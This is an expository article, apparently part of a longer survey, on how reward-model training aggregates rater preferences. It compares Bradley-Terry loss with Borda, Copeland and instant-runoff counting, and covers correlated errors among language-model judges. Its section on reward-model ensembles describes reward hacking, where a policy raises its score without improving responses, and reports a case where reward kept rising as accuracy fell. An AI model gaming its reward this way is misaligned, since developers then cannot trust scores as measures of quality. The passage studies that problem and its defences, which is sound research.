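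Their example has two features and two groups of raters. Response a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). The larger group values both features equally and ranks a, b, c. The smaller group dislikes the first feature, ignores the second and ranks c, b, a. Because the two rankings are opposite, the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. A weighted sum of the features can do this only if it gives the second feature zero weight.

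Ge and colleagues then give every response a near-identical twin, which hardly changes the fit. Suppose c's twin has features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer the twin to c, but the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the first feature and scores the twin lower. Because the two responses are so similar, the unanimous comparison has little influence on the weights, and the larger, disputed differences determine them. An unrestricted reward model would rank the twin above c, as the Borda count does.

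Modern reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that flexibility alone doesn't always prevent the Bradley-Terry loss from overruling a unanimous preference. This still happens on some dataset for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. But their construction for a polynomial of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 112 at degree 10. These existence proofs don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes on ordinary data.

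Hollender and Kraiczy also found that the choice of compared responses can partly fix the problem. Under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions of the feature space. It can still contradict pairwise majorities. Real pairs won't meet these conditions exactly, but a developer could choose or reweight pairs to come closer.

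Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more flexible reward model, which can tell more responses apart, also has to fit more of the raters' disagreements, including majority cycles that no set of scores can match. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best. The Borda theorem is therefore a good guide to which way standard training leans, but it can't predict the order a particular reward model will learn.

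### Why changing the pairwise loss cannot give instant-runoff

Any loss summed over pooled pairs depends only on how many raters prefer each response to each other response. Two sets of rankings with the same pairwise totals therefore produce the same scores, whatever the shape of the loss. Instant-runoff can pick different winners from two such sets, as a three-candidate example in *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (Tuynman and Mathieu, 2026) shows. The first column below contains the example's starting rankings. The paper compares these with rankings that have the same pairwise totals but give A the fewest first places, and the second column is one such set.

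| Ranking | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20% | 10% |
| A, C, B | 25% | 10% |
| B, A, C | 5% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 25% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 15% | 40% |
| C, B, A | 10% | 0% |

In both sets, 60% of voters prefer A to B, while A and C tie at 50%, as do B and C. Under instant-runoff, C has the fewest first-place votes in the first set and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 60 to 40. In the second set, A has only 20% of first-place votes and is eliminated first, leaving B and C tied. A reward model trained on the pooled pairs would receive identical data from both sets and so would rank A first in each.

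Pairwise totals also cannot determine scores on top-weighted scales. Suppose one rater ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. If they change to A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair is still tied at one vote each. But on the reciprocal scale, B leads A by a third of a point before the change and trails by a third after it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda's equal steps are the only positional scale that pairwise totals can reproduce. Copeland's rule also needs only those totals.

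Pooling judgments from different raters loses information about each rater's ranking. If one rater judges every pair without contradicting themselves, and the dataset records who made each judgment, a developer can rebuild that rater's ranking and include it in an instant-runoff count.

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) analyse the Bradley-Terry loss and propose two others, one for Copeland's rule and one for the Kemeny ranking. None of the three corresponds to instant-runoff. Their Kemeny loss is σ(−(r(y) − r(z))/τ) for a rater who prefers y to z. When τ is small, this is close to one if the scores contradict the rater's preference and close to zero if they match it, so the total loss is roughly the number of judgments the scores contradict.

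The result for Copeland's rule is weaker because the proof considers each pair separately. If we sum the Copeland loss over all pairs and make its cut-off sharp, it weights each pair by the size of the majority, which affects the Kemeny ranking but not Copeland's rule. The two rules give the same order when the majorities are consistent with a single ranking, so the difference matters mainly when there are cycles.

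An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. They did not train a language model, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for a reward model that has to generalise.

### Counting before training

The most direct way to use another rule is to replace the rankings for each prompt with one consensus order, split that order into pairs and train the reward model as usual. Instant-runoff needs rankings of the same responses from several raters, which few preference datasets have. Borda counting and Copeland's rule can also work from pairwise totals.

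In the thirteen-rater example, Borda's order is C, A, B and repeated runoff's is B, C, A. They produce these training labels:

| Pair | Raters' preference | Preferred in Borda's order | Preferred in repeated runoff's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, by 7 to 6 | A | B |
| A and C | C, by 7 to 6 | C | C |
| B and C | C, by 9 to 4 | C | B |

The repeated-runoff and Borda orders agree on one of the three pairs. Each contradicts one majority, made up of nine raters for repeated runoff and seven for Borda. The elimination order (B, A, C) is the reverse of Borda's, so a developer who chose it would train the reward model in the opposite direction on every pair.

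A consensus order hides how divided the raters were, because a 7-to-6 split and a unanimous preference produce the same label. When the reward model trains on the original judgments, the six dissenting ones keep the scores close together. When it trains only on the consensus label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops and on what the model learns from other prompts. If the model ends up giving an 88% probability that A is better than B, A's score is two points higher. With β at 5, that difference multiplies A's odds by about 22,000, compared with 1.7 for the gap of 0.10 that the original judgments support.

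An explicit Borda count is therefore hard to justify for complete rankings. Training on all the raters' pairs already tends to produce the same order, and it keeps the vote shares. The developer could attach vote shares to the consensus labels, but repeated runoff doesn't provide a share for every pair. For example, it never compares B with C head to head.

Replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label is a more common form of counting before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, and that it changes the resulting order from Borda's to Copeland's. *BalancedDPO* (2025) applies the idea to image reward models, taking a majority vote across several of them on which of two images is better. The models score on very different scales, so averaging their scores could let one model dominate. A majority vote discards the size of each model's preference,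 but this loses less information when the sizes aren't comparable.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers one response to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which half the raters prefer the second of two responses by three points and the other half prefer the first by one, so the second is better on average. If the sizes of the two preferences are swapped, the first is better on average. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so no counting rule can tell the cases apart. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes to choose may provide some of the missing information.

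Counting rankings separately for each prompt also doesn't control how the model generalises between prompts. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes how standard training combines preferences by Borda count across prompts that a model cannot tell apart. A reward model trained on repeated-runoff orders could therefore still average them in a Borda-like way across prompts it treats as similar.

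### Choosing among sampled responses

A policy can also generate several responses to a prompt, and a panel can pick one to show the user or to use as an example in supervised fine-tuning. Instant-runoff suits this use because only the winner matters. In the thirteen-rater example, Borda would choose C and instant-runoff would choose B, and the disagreement over the lower places would have no effect.

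The panel has to rank every new batch of responses, so its members will usually be reward models or language-model judges. Keeping only the winner discards its margin and the order of the other responses. This matters little when the aim is a single good answer, but it matters more when the winners become training examples, because a response that barely won has the same influence as one that every rater put first.

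*VisConf* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the points scale matters here. The method samples eight to 32 answers to each question about an image and ranks them by estimated quality. Each sample then counts as a vote for its final answer, and higher-ranked samples get more weight. Average accuracy varied only from 54.9% to 55.2% across four Borda-type scales, which ranged from nearly equal weights to weights that strongly favoured the top ranks. But all the points came from a single ranking, so the experiment is little evidence of how much the scale would matter for a panel whose members disagree.

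### Setting the reward during training

A count can also replace the reward model's scores while the policy is learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If a panel ranks the responses, the result of counting those rankings can serve as the reward.

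Borda totals in the thirteen-rater example average 13 points, so C is 3 points above average, A is 1 below and B is 2 below. Repeated runoff gives only a ranking, with B first, C second and A third. If the steps between places are treated as equal, B scores 1 above average, C scores the average and A scores 1 below. Training on these scores would make B less likely under Borda but more likely under repeated runoff.

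*JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) uses a Borda-type count in this way. Several judges rank the whole group of responses, with ties allowed, and the method averages their normalised rank scores. It then sorts the responses by that average and bases the reward on their final places, which discards the margins between the averages. Since each judge ranks every response, a developer could replace the averaging with repeated runoff without collecting more data. The runoff would need a rule for ties, such as giving each tied response a full vote.

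Many systems ask a judge for pairwise comparisons instead. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a round-robin, in which the judge compares every pair of responses, as its standard of accuracy. A response's share of wins in the round-robin is its Borda score divided by the number of opponents. With 16 responses, a round-robin needs 120 comparisons for every prompt, so *ArenaRL* also looks for tournaments that need fewer.

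*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by comparing each new response only with the current best, worst and median. A response's raw share of wins would then depend on its opponents, so the method fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) looks more like instant-runoff. A judge picks winners from small random groups, the winners advance and earn points, and the tournament repeats several times. But no votes transfer from an eliminated response to another, and the judge's choices within each group decide which responses are eliminated.

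Ranks are arguably better than scores when judges differ in how they score. *EvoLM* (2026) compared five ways of combining the rewards of five small language-model judges, none of them Borda or instant-runoff. Averaging the scores achieved 37.9% on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 46.2% for the best method, probably because the judges used their scales differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that applies similar reasoning to a single reward model. GOPO rewards responses only for their rank, on the grounds that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which response is better but not by how much.

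That argument is slightly overstated, because a gap in Bradley-Terry scores does estimate how often raters would prefer one response to the other. Rank-based rewards also spread responses out even when they are similar. If eight responses are almost equally good, the top one still receives the full reward for first place and the bottom one the full penalty for last, so the policy may learn from differences that are mostly noise. Borda places and runoff places both have this problem, but Borda totals can avoid it. When judges order similar responses almost at random, the totals are close together, and the rewards stay small unless the training algorithm rescales them.

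## Direct comparisons in language-model systems

Several studies have tested Borda and instant-runoff on rankings that language models produced, which are closer to AI preference data than basketball forecasts are. They used the rules to choose answers or rank finished systems, and none trained a reward model on the output of either rule.

### Ranking the answers to one question eight times

Language models usually get more questions right if they answer each one several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) changed this method by having the model rank several possible answers each time. They combined each model's eight rankings per question by instant-runoff, Borda or the reciprocal scale.

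The experiments covered ten models and six tasks. Three tasks were multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and algebra. The other three were open-ended: models had to complete facts, work out dates and unscramble words. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the six tasks. "Majority voting" is the usual method, applied to eight single answers.

| Model | Majority voting | Instant-runoff | Borda | Reciprocal scale |
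|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.47 | 65.23 | 64.67 | 65.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13 | 64.76 | 64.72 | 65.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.66 | 54.56 | 53.94 | 54.26 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.73 | 69.34 | 68.63 | 69.53 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.04 | 71.25 | 70.72 | 71.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.03 | 71.98 | 71.90 | 72.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.45 | 75.55 | 75.31 | 75.40 |
| Phi-3-7B | 71.35 | 72.84 | 72.21 | 72.72 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.36 | 76.30 | 76.21 | 76.69 |
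| GPT-4-turbo | 86.93 | 87.41 | 87.09 | 87.30 |

Instant-runoff beat Borda on all ten models, but only by 0.04 to 0.71 points, with an average of about 0.4. Both rules gained much more over majority voting, 2.6 points for instant-runoff and 2.2 for Borda. Both also beat a reward model that scored the sampled answers and picked the highest-scoring one. GPT-4-turbo was the only model for which the choice of rule mattered more than the switch from majority voting to rankings, because Borda gained 0.16 points over majority voting there.

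The reciprocal scale, which gives more weight to top ranks but eliminates no options, beat instant-runoff on six of the ten models. Instant-runoff's advantage over Borda may therefore come from the weight it gives to first places rather than from eliminating options and transferring votes.

Ten wins out of ten is weaker evidence than ten independent wins would be, because all the models answered the same questions. The results also vary by task.

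| Task | Questions | Instant-runoff's average lead, in points | Models on which instant-runoff led | Models on which Borda led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1,221 | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| School science | 1,172 | 0.6 | 8 | 2 |
| Algebra | 254 | 1.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Completing facts | 300 | −0.9 | 2 | 7 |
| Working out dates | 369 | 1.0 | 7 | 2 |
| Unscrambling words | 300 | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |

The 1.3-point lead in algebra is about three questions out of 254. Over all 3,616 questions, instant-runoff gave about 13 more correct answers per model than Borda. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments, the standard deviation on a single task was usually between 0.1 and 1 point, so many of the gaps on individual tasks could be noise.

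The first three tasks gave each model a fixed set of options, so its rankings were complete. In the last three, the model wrote its own candidates, usually four or five, so its lists were partial rankings that could name different candidates. Instant-runoff's average lead over Borda was about 0.7 points on the multiple-choice tasks and 0.1 on the open-ended ones. The lead should have been larger on the open-ended tasks if missing entries were Borda's main weakness, as they may have been in the basketball-draft study. Three tasks of each kind are too few to settle this, especially since the dates and facts tasks gave opposite results.

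### A worked case and a faulty algorithm

One of the examples in Wang and colleagues asks what people might do when they dance just for fun. The correct answer is D, "move around". The model's eight rankings were:

| Number of rankings | Order |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, E, D, C, B |
| 1 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 2 | D, E, A, C, B |
| 2 | E, D, A, C, B |
| 1 | B, D, E, C, A |

A has the most first-place votes, three, so counting only first places would choose the wrong answer. Instant-runoff eliminates C and then B, whose one vote passes to D. A and D now have three votes each and E has two, so E drops out. Both of E's votes pass to D, which wins 5 to 3.

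A also loses under the Borda count, with 20 points, but D and E tie on 24, so a tie-break would have to decide between the right answer and a wrong one. Wang and colleagues break ties by the probability that the model assigned to the words of each answer, or by asking the model if those probabilities aren't available. In the two tasks for which they report tie rates, instant-runoff tied on 3.8% and 4.3% of questions and Borda on 4.4% and 4.0%. These rates are about ten times the average gap in accuracy between the rules, so the tie-breaks could account for some of that gap.

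The paper's pseudocode for instant-runoff appears to contain a mistake. If no candidate answer has a majority, it removes the last entry from every list instead of the weakest candidate. Removing last entries doesn't change any first places while the lists have at least two entries, so a count that starts without a majority would never reach one. The worked examples remove the weakest candidate and transfer its votes correctly, so the reported results probably come from ordinary instant-runoff, though only the released code could confirm this.

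### Whether the lower places help

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain over majority voting came from voting with the full rankings, not from the prompt that asks for them. They tested the prompt alone by taking the top answer from a single ranked response. This was not consistently better than asking for one answer, and it was worse on the fact-completion task.

Another of their tests complicates that conclusion. With lists of only one candidate, all three rules just counted first places, yet they still beat majority voting on the fact-completion task. Something other than the counting rule must have caused that part of the gain. On the common-sense questions, the rules beat majority voting only when lists had at least two candidates, and accuracy rose as the lists grew to five, so the lower places seem to have helped there.

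Giving second place as much weight as first removed the accuracy gain of ranked voting over majority voting. In a test on four models, Wang and colleagues gave one vote to each of the top two answers on every list. Average accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 70.7% for majority voting, 72.5% for Borda and 72.9% for instant-runoff.

A fairer way to test whether the lower places in a ranking help is to compare methods that use them with a count of only the first places in the same rankings. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) made this comparison in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, using eight models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they collected ten rankings from copies of one model, so the raters probably shared many errors. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight models.

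| Benchmark | One ranking chosen at random | First places only | Borda | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge, four options | 64.4% | 66.6% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version, ten options | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.5% | 36.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science, four options | 80.9% | 82.5% | 82.1% | 82.5% |

Instant-runoff beat Borda in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in eight and tied in four. Averaged over all 24, instant-runoff and counting only first places both scored 61.7%, and Borda scored 61.6%. Combining ten rankings worked better than using one, but the ranks below first place added almost nothing on average.

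The two studies' results for the lower places may differ because the models were given different prompts. Wang and colleagues showed their models worked examples that discussed how plausible each option was before ranking it, which may have led those models to consider the lower places more carefully than the other study's models did. Human annotators could also take more care with the lower places if the interface asks them to justify a full ranking rather than just fill in every place.

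On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, Borda beat instant-runoff for five of the eight models, including by 1.9 points for LLaMA-3-8B and 2.0 for GPT-3.5. The lower places in the rankings were perhaps more useful with ten options than with four, since random lower places should have hurt Borda more with ten. But instant-runoff led by 1.9 points for GLM-4-9B, so the pattern may depend on the model.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten raters with ones that ranked at random. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most rules kept their accuracy until four raters were random, and counting first places was unexpectedly robust. Borda needed a slightly larger panel than the other rules to reach its full accuracy.

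### Ranking every system

The question-answering studies mainly test whether a rule picks the right winner. On the rest of the order, instant-runoff did far worse.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions, and each ranked all six answers, including its own. The study combined the rankings for each question and compared the resulting order with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between pairs of answers. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two orders, averaged over the questions. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about zero for unrelated ones. For instant-runoff, models are ordered by when they were eliminated.

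| Questions | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, written by GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| School mathematics | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Chinese examinations | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| Difficult science | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Following instructions | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Programming | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| General knowledge | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | −0.04 |
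| Creative writing | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.15 |

Instant-runoff's one good result, in school mathematics, must be an error. The study also reports that half of the correlations there were 0.20 or lower and three-quarters were 0.33 or lower, so the average could not be above 0.40.

The other results are surprisingly bad even for elimination order, which depends heavily on tie-breaks when there are so few raters. If all six raters ranked the models in exactly the leaderboard's order, the best model would win, and the correlation would average 0.33 even if random tie-breaks ordered the other five.

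An average below zero needs another explanation. The count may often have picked poor winners, the tie-break may have followed a fixed list of models, or the code may have reversed the order. The results are a good reason to avoid elimination order on small panels, but the study did not test repeated runoff, so they are not evidence against it.

The leaderboard is also an imperfect standard. It gives one order of the models for each subject, but the quality of their answers varies from question to question, so a rule could rank the answers to a particular question perfectly and still get a low score. This problem affects all the rules, so it doesn't explain why instant-runoff did so much worse than Borda.

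Zhao and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. They measured how often each rule ranked the right answer in its top two or three, which favors rules that put wrong answers last. Borda and ranked pairs, a rule based on pairwise majorities, were among the best on this measure. The study's version of instant-runoff also ranked the answers below the winner by elimination order.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* also tested partial rankings, using six other models. Each evaluator ranked only three of the six answers, and the Kemeny orders matched the leaderboard about as well as with complete rankings. This is encouraging for developers who cannot show every response to every rater. However, the subsets were designed to connect all the models, and rankings collected haphazardly may not connect them.

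### Comparisons between Borda and other rules

Several recent studies compared Borda with rules other than instant-runoff and usually found little difference. The most similar to the basketball-draft study is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), which ran a forecasting tournament on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each language model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, and the number of wins for each project determined its place in that model's ranking by expected funds.

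The researchers combined the models' forecasts by Borda, by Copeland, by adding up wins, and by adding up wins after putting each model's totals on a common scale. All four methods gave similar results. Forecasts from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money raised. A combination of the top three models reached about 0.69, and no larger group beat the best model. One pair of models reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

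Comparing a group with the best model is a demanding test, because nobody knew beforehand which model that would be. The average model scored only 0.51, so a developer who doesn't know which rater is best may still gain from combining several.

The tournament also shows how much the measure of accuracy matters. A ranking based on the judgments of 346 managers had a correlation of only 0.19 with the outcomes, compared with 0.45 for the best of three trained investors. Yet the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the investor's top five raised 50% as much. The managers' ranking might therefore score higher than the investor's on a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks.

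Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ways to rank 20 models that had each attempted the same mathematics problems 80 times. Most methods ranked the models in nearly the same order as average accuracy did. Depending on the benchmark, 19 to 34 of the other methods gave exactly that order.

This result is not independent support for Borda, because a Borda count in which tied models share their points must rank the models in the same order as average accuracy, the standard the study used. Each attempt divides the models into those that solved the problem and those that failed. A model that succeeds gets exactly ten more Borda points than one that fails, however many others succeed.

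Nanson's rule, a relative of instant-runoff that repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda totals, was one of the methods whose rankings differed most from the ranking by average accuracy. When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt per problem, pooled over four benchmarks, a version of Nanson's rule was the most stable method, with a correlation of 0.89 between its ranking and the one it produced from all 80 attempts. It was less accurate by the study's standard, the ranking by average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.87 for the best methods.

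Other studies come closer to training but do not compare instant-runoff with Borda. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trained versions of a small language model on preferences from different groups of people, but did not vary the rule for combining those preferences. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce all ranked the finished models in the same order.

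*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a method based on Borda and Copeland gave better rankings and more stable reward estimates than comparing random pairs when annotation was almost unlimited. With a limited budget, another way of choosing pairs worked better. The baseline was a way of collecting comparisons rather than a rule for combining them, so the result does not show how Borda would perform against another rule on the same data.

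The name "Borda" can also be misleading. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a "Borda reward" that measures how well one ranking matches another, rather than combining the views of several raters. It gives a model points only for items in exactly the right place, with more points for higher places. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, the order B, C, D, A earns nothing, although half of its pairs are in the right order.

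## When raters share their errors

When raters make independent errors, adding more raters makes the count more accurate, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. But raters of AI responses often make the same mistakes. Language models learn from overlapping text. Reward models may start from the same base model and learn from the same preference data. Annotators on a project usually follow the same instructions, so a guideline that praises thoroughness could lead all of them to overrate long answers. Raters can also share a taste that no instruction mentions. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine language-model judges, considers length, style and readability as features that may sway many judges at once.

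No counting rule can correct a mistake that every rater makes. If they all rank the longest response first, Borda counting and instant-runoff both choose it. This may be why the rules scored almost the same on average when Zhao and colleagues combined ten rankings from copies of one model. The choice of rule matters more when only some raters share an error, and its effect then depends on the size of that group.

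### The effective number of votes

Suppose k raters score a response, their errors all have variance σ², and the mean correlation between two raters' errors is r. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The average of n independent raters has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that would carry as much information as the panel:

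effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey sampling. If r is zero, each rater counts as one full vote, and if r is one, the whole panel counts as a single vote. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

| Mean correlation | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | 20 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | none |
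| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In the last row, going from nine raters to 20 adds about a fifth of a vote.

A Borda total is a sum of points, so the formula applies directly to errors in those points. Instant-runoff has no equally simple formula, because an error can change which candidate is eliminated and therefore where other votes go. But the vote totals in each round are still sums over raters, so adding raters who repeat the same error does little to correct those totals.

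### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common answer.

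The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models gave 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The last column below comes from simulations in which each model kept its own pattern of errors but made them independently of the other models.

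| Task | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

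RewardBench is the closest of these tasks to preference data, and its panel has the fewest effective votes. With only two responses to compare, Borda counting and instant-runoff both reduce to a majority vote, so either would also have scored 92.7%. Independent judges would have scored about seven points higher.

The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the four tasks, but a developer can't tell which judge is best without the right answers. A panel is still safer than a judge picked at random. In the main test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points below the panel.

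Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94. Using judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

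Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this correlation, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. If the human majority is wrong about a pair of sentences, models that answer it correctly will appear to share an error. However, the correlation was at least as high on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. The panel also had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs in the main test where at least 80% of people agreed.

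Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. One method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes from the votes alone. Another weights judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting on any task. A third method, which set the weights from the measured correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate at choosing explanations.

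None of these methods is a ranking rule, and the judges gave single answers, so for three or more responses the results apply to Borda and instant-runoff only by analogy. Longer rankings could add information if the judges' errors were less similar in the lower ranks. But it seems optimistic to expect a different counting rule to recover what weights based on the right answers could not.

People seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tasks, which implies mean correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. Nine such people would have roughly 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

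This comparison favors the people. The answer key is the majority opinion of the same hundred annotators, so a mistake most of them made counts as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from everyone's pooled answers, without tracking individuals. Annotators who work for one company and attend the same training sessions could be much more alike.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often combine reward models to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its score without giving better responses. If the reward models have different weaknesses, a response that gets an undeserved high score from one should not get one from the rest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes 2023 work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues that tested such ensembles. The ensembles often reduced reward hacking, and they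 worked better when their members already differed before being trained as reward models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the members still shared some errors, which a policy could exploit.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for both results. It proves that a policy trained on an imperfect reward will do almost as well as one trained on the right reward if the two rewards are close enough. Averaging several reward models brings the reward closer to the right one when their errors are unbiased and cancel out. Models fine-tuned from the same base may share errors, which averaging does not remove.

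Many ensembles share a base model because this takes less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which the members share a network and differ only in their final layer. In a second design, each member also has its own small set of trainable weights inside the network, and this design was more effective against reward hacking.

Using different base models isn't a complete solution. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators: itself and three models from other developers. Its accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. Having the model judge itself may have made the reward easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed throughout training.

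Afrin and Shihab explain why optimisation makes shared errors more harmful. Suppose a policy writes K responses and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. That response is likely to be one that the panel has overrated. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and if we ignore any error that affects all the responses equally, the panel overrates its choice on average by at most

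√(2v × log K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 have a v about four times as large as nine independent judges, so the limit is twice as high. Going from four responses to 256 doubles it again. The result concerns average scores, which makes it more relevant to Borda than to instant-runoff, but searching through many responses should also find the ones that a runoff panel overrates.

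### A lone outlier and a bloc

Fisher and Montague's example of great basketball players can show what happens when several raters share an odd opinion. When only one list put Robert Horry first, he came fifth under Borda and seventh under repeated runoff. Suppose two more people submit the same list, perhaps because they also rank players by championships won.

Horry now has 15 Borda points, five from each copy. He comes fourth, behind Jordan with 29, Abdul-Jabbar with 21 and James with 16.

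Under repeated runoff, with majorities taken over active lists, Jordan, James, Abdul-Jabbar and Russell still fill the first four places, because the other four lists, a majority of the seven, end up supporting each of them in turn. For fifth place, Horry has three votes, and Bryant and Johnson have two each. Johnson has the worse average position of the two, so he drops out. The two lists that supported him have no players left, so Horry wins with three of the five active lists. He would also have won if Bryant had dropped out instead.

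| Copies of the unusual list | Total lists | Horry's place under Borda | Horry's place under repeated runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Fifth | Seventh |
| 3 | 7 | Fourth | Fifth |
| 5 | 9 | Third | First |

With five copies, the bloc has a majority and repeated runoff reproduces its list: Horry, Abdul-Jabbar, Jordan, Pippen, Bryant. Borda still puts Jordan first, because the bloc ranks him third and everyone else ranks him first.

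Elimination therefore protects the result against a lone outlier, but less well against a bloc, and not at all against a majority bloc. Other rules that follow pairwise majorities have the same weakness. Borda gives a small bloc more influence, but it also lets the remaining raters limit a large one's. Kohli's results suggest that large blocs are the more realistic problem for panels of language models, which counts against instant-runoff there. A panel of varied human annotators with one careless member is closer to the original example.

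### Giving a bloc less weight

A developer who knows that some raters share errors can reduce their weight. In the thirteen-rater example, suppose the six raters who prefer A are versions of one reward model, and their errors have a mean correlation of 0.4. Together they are worth 6/(1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2 votes, so each of their rankings gets a weight of one third.

| Count | Six raters at full weight | Six raters weighted as two votes |
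|---|---|---|
| Borda | C 16, A 12, B 11 | C 12, B 11, A 4 |
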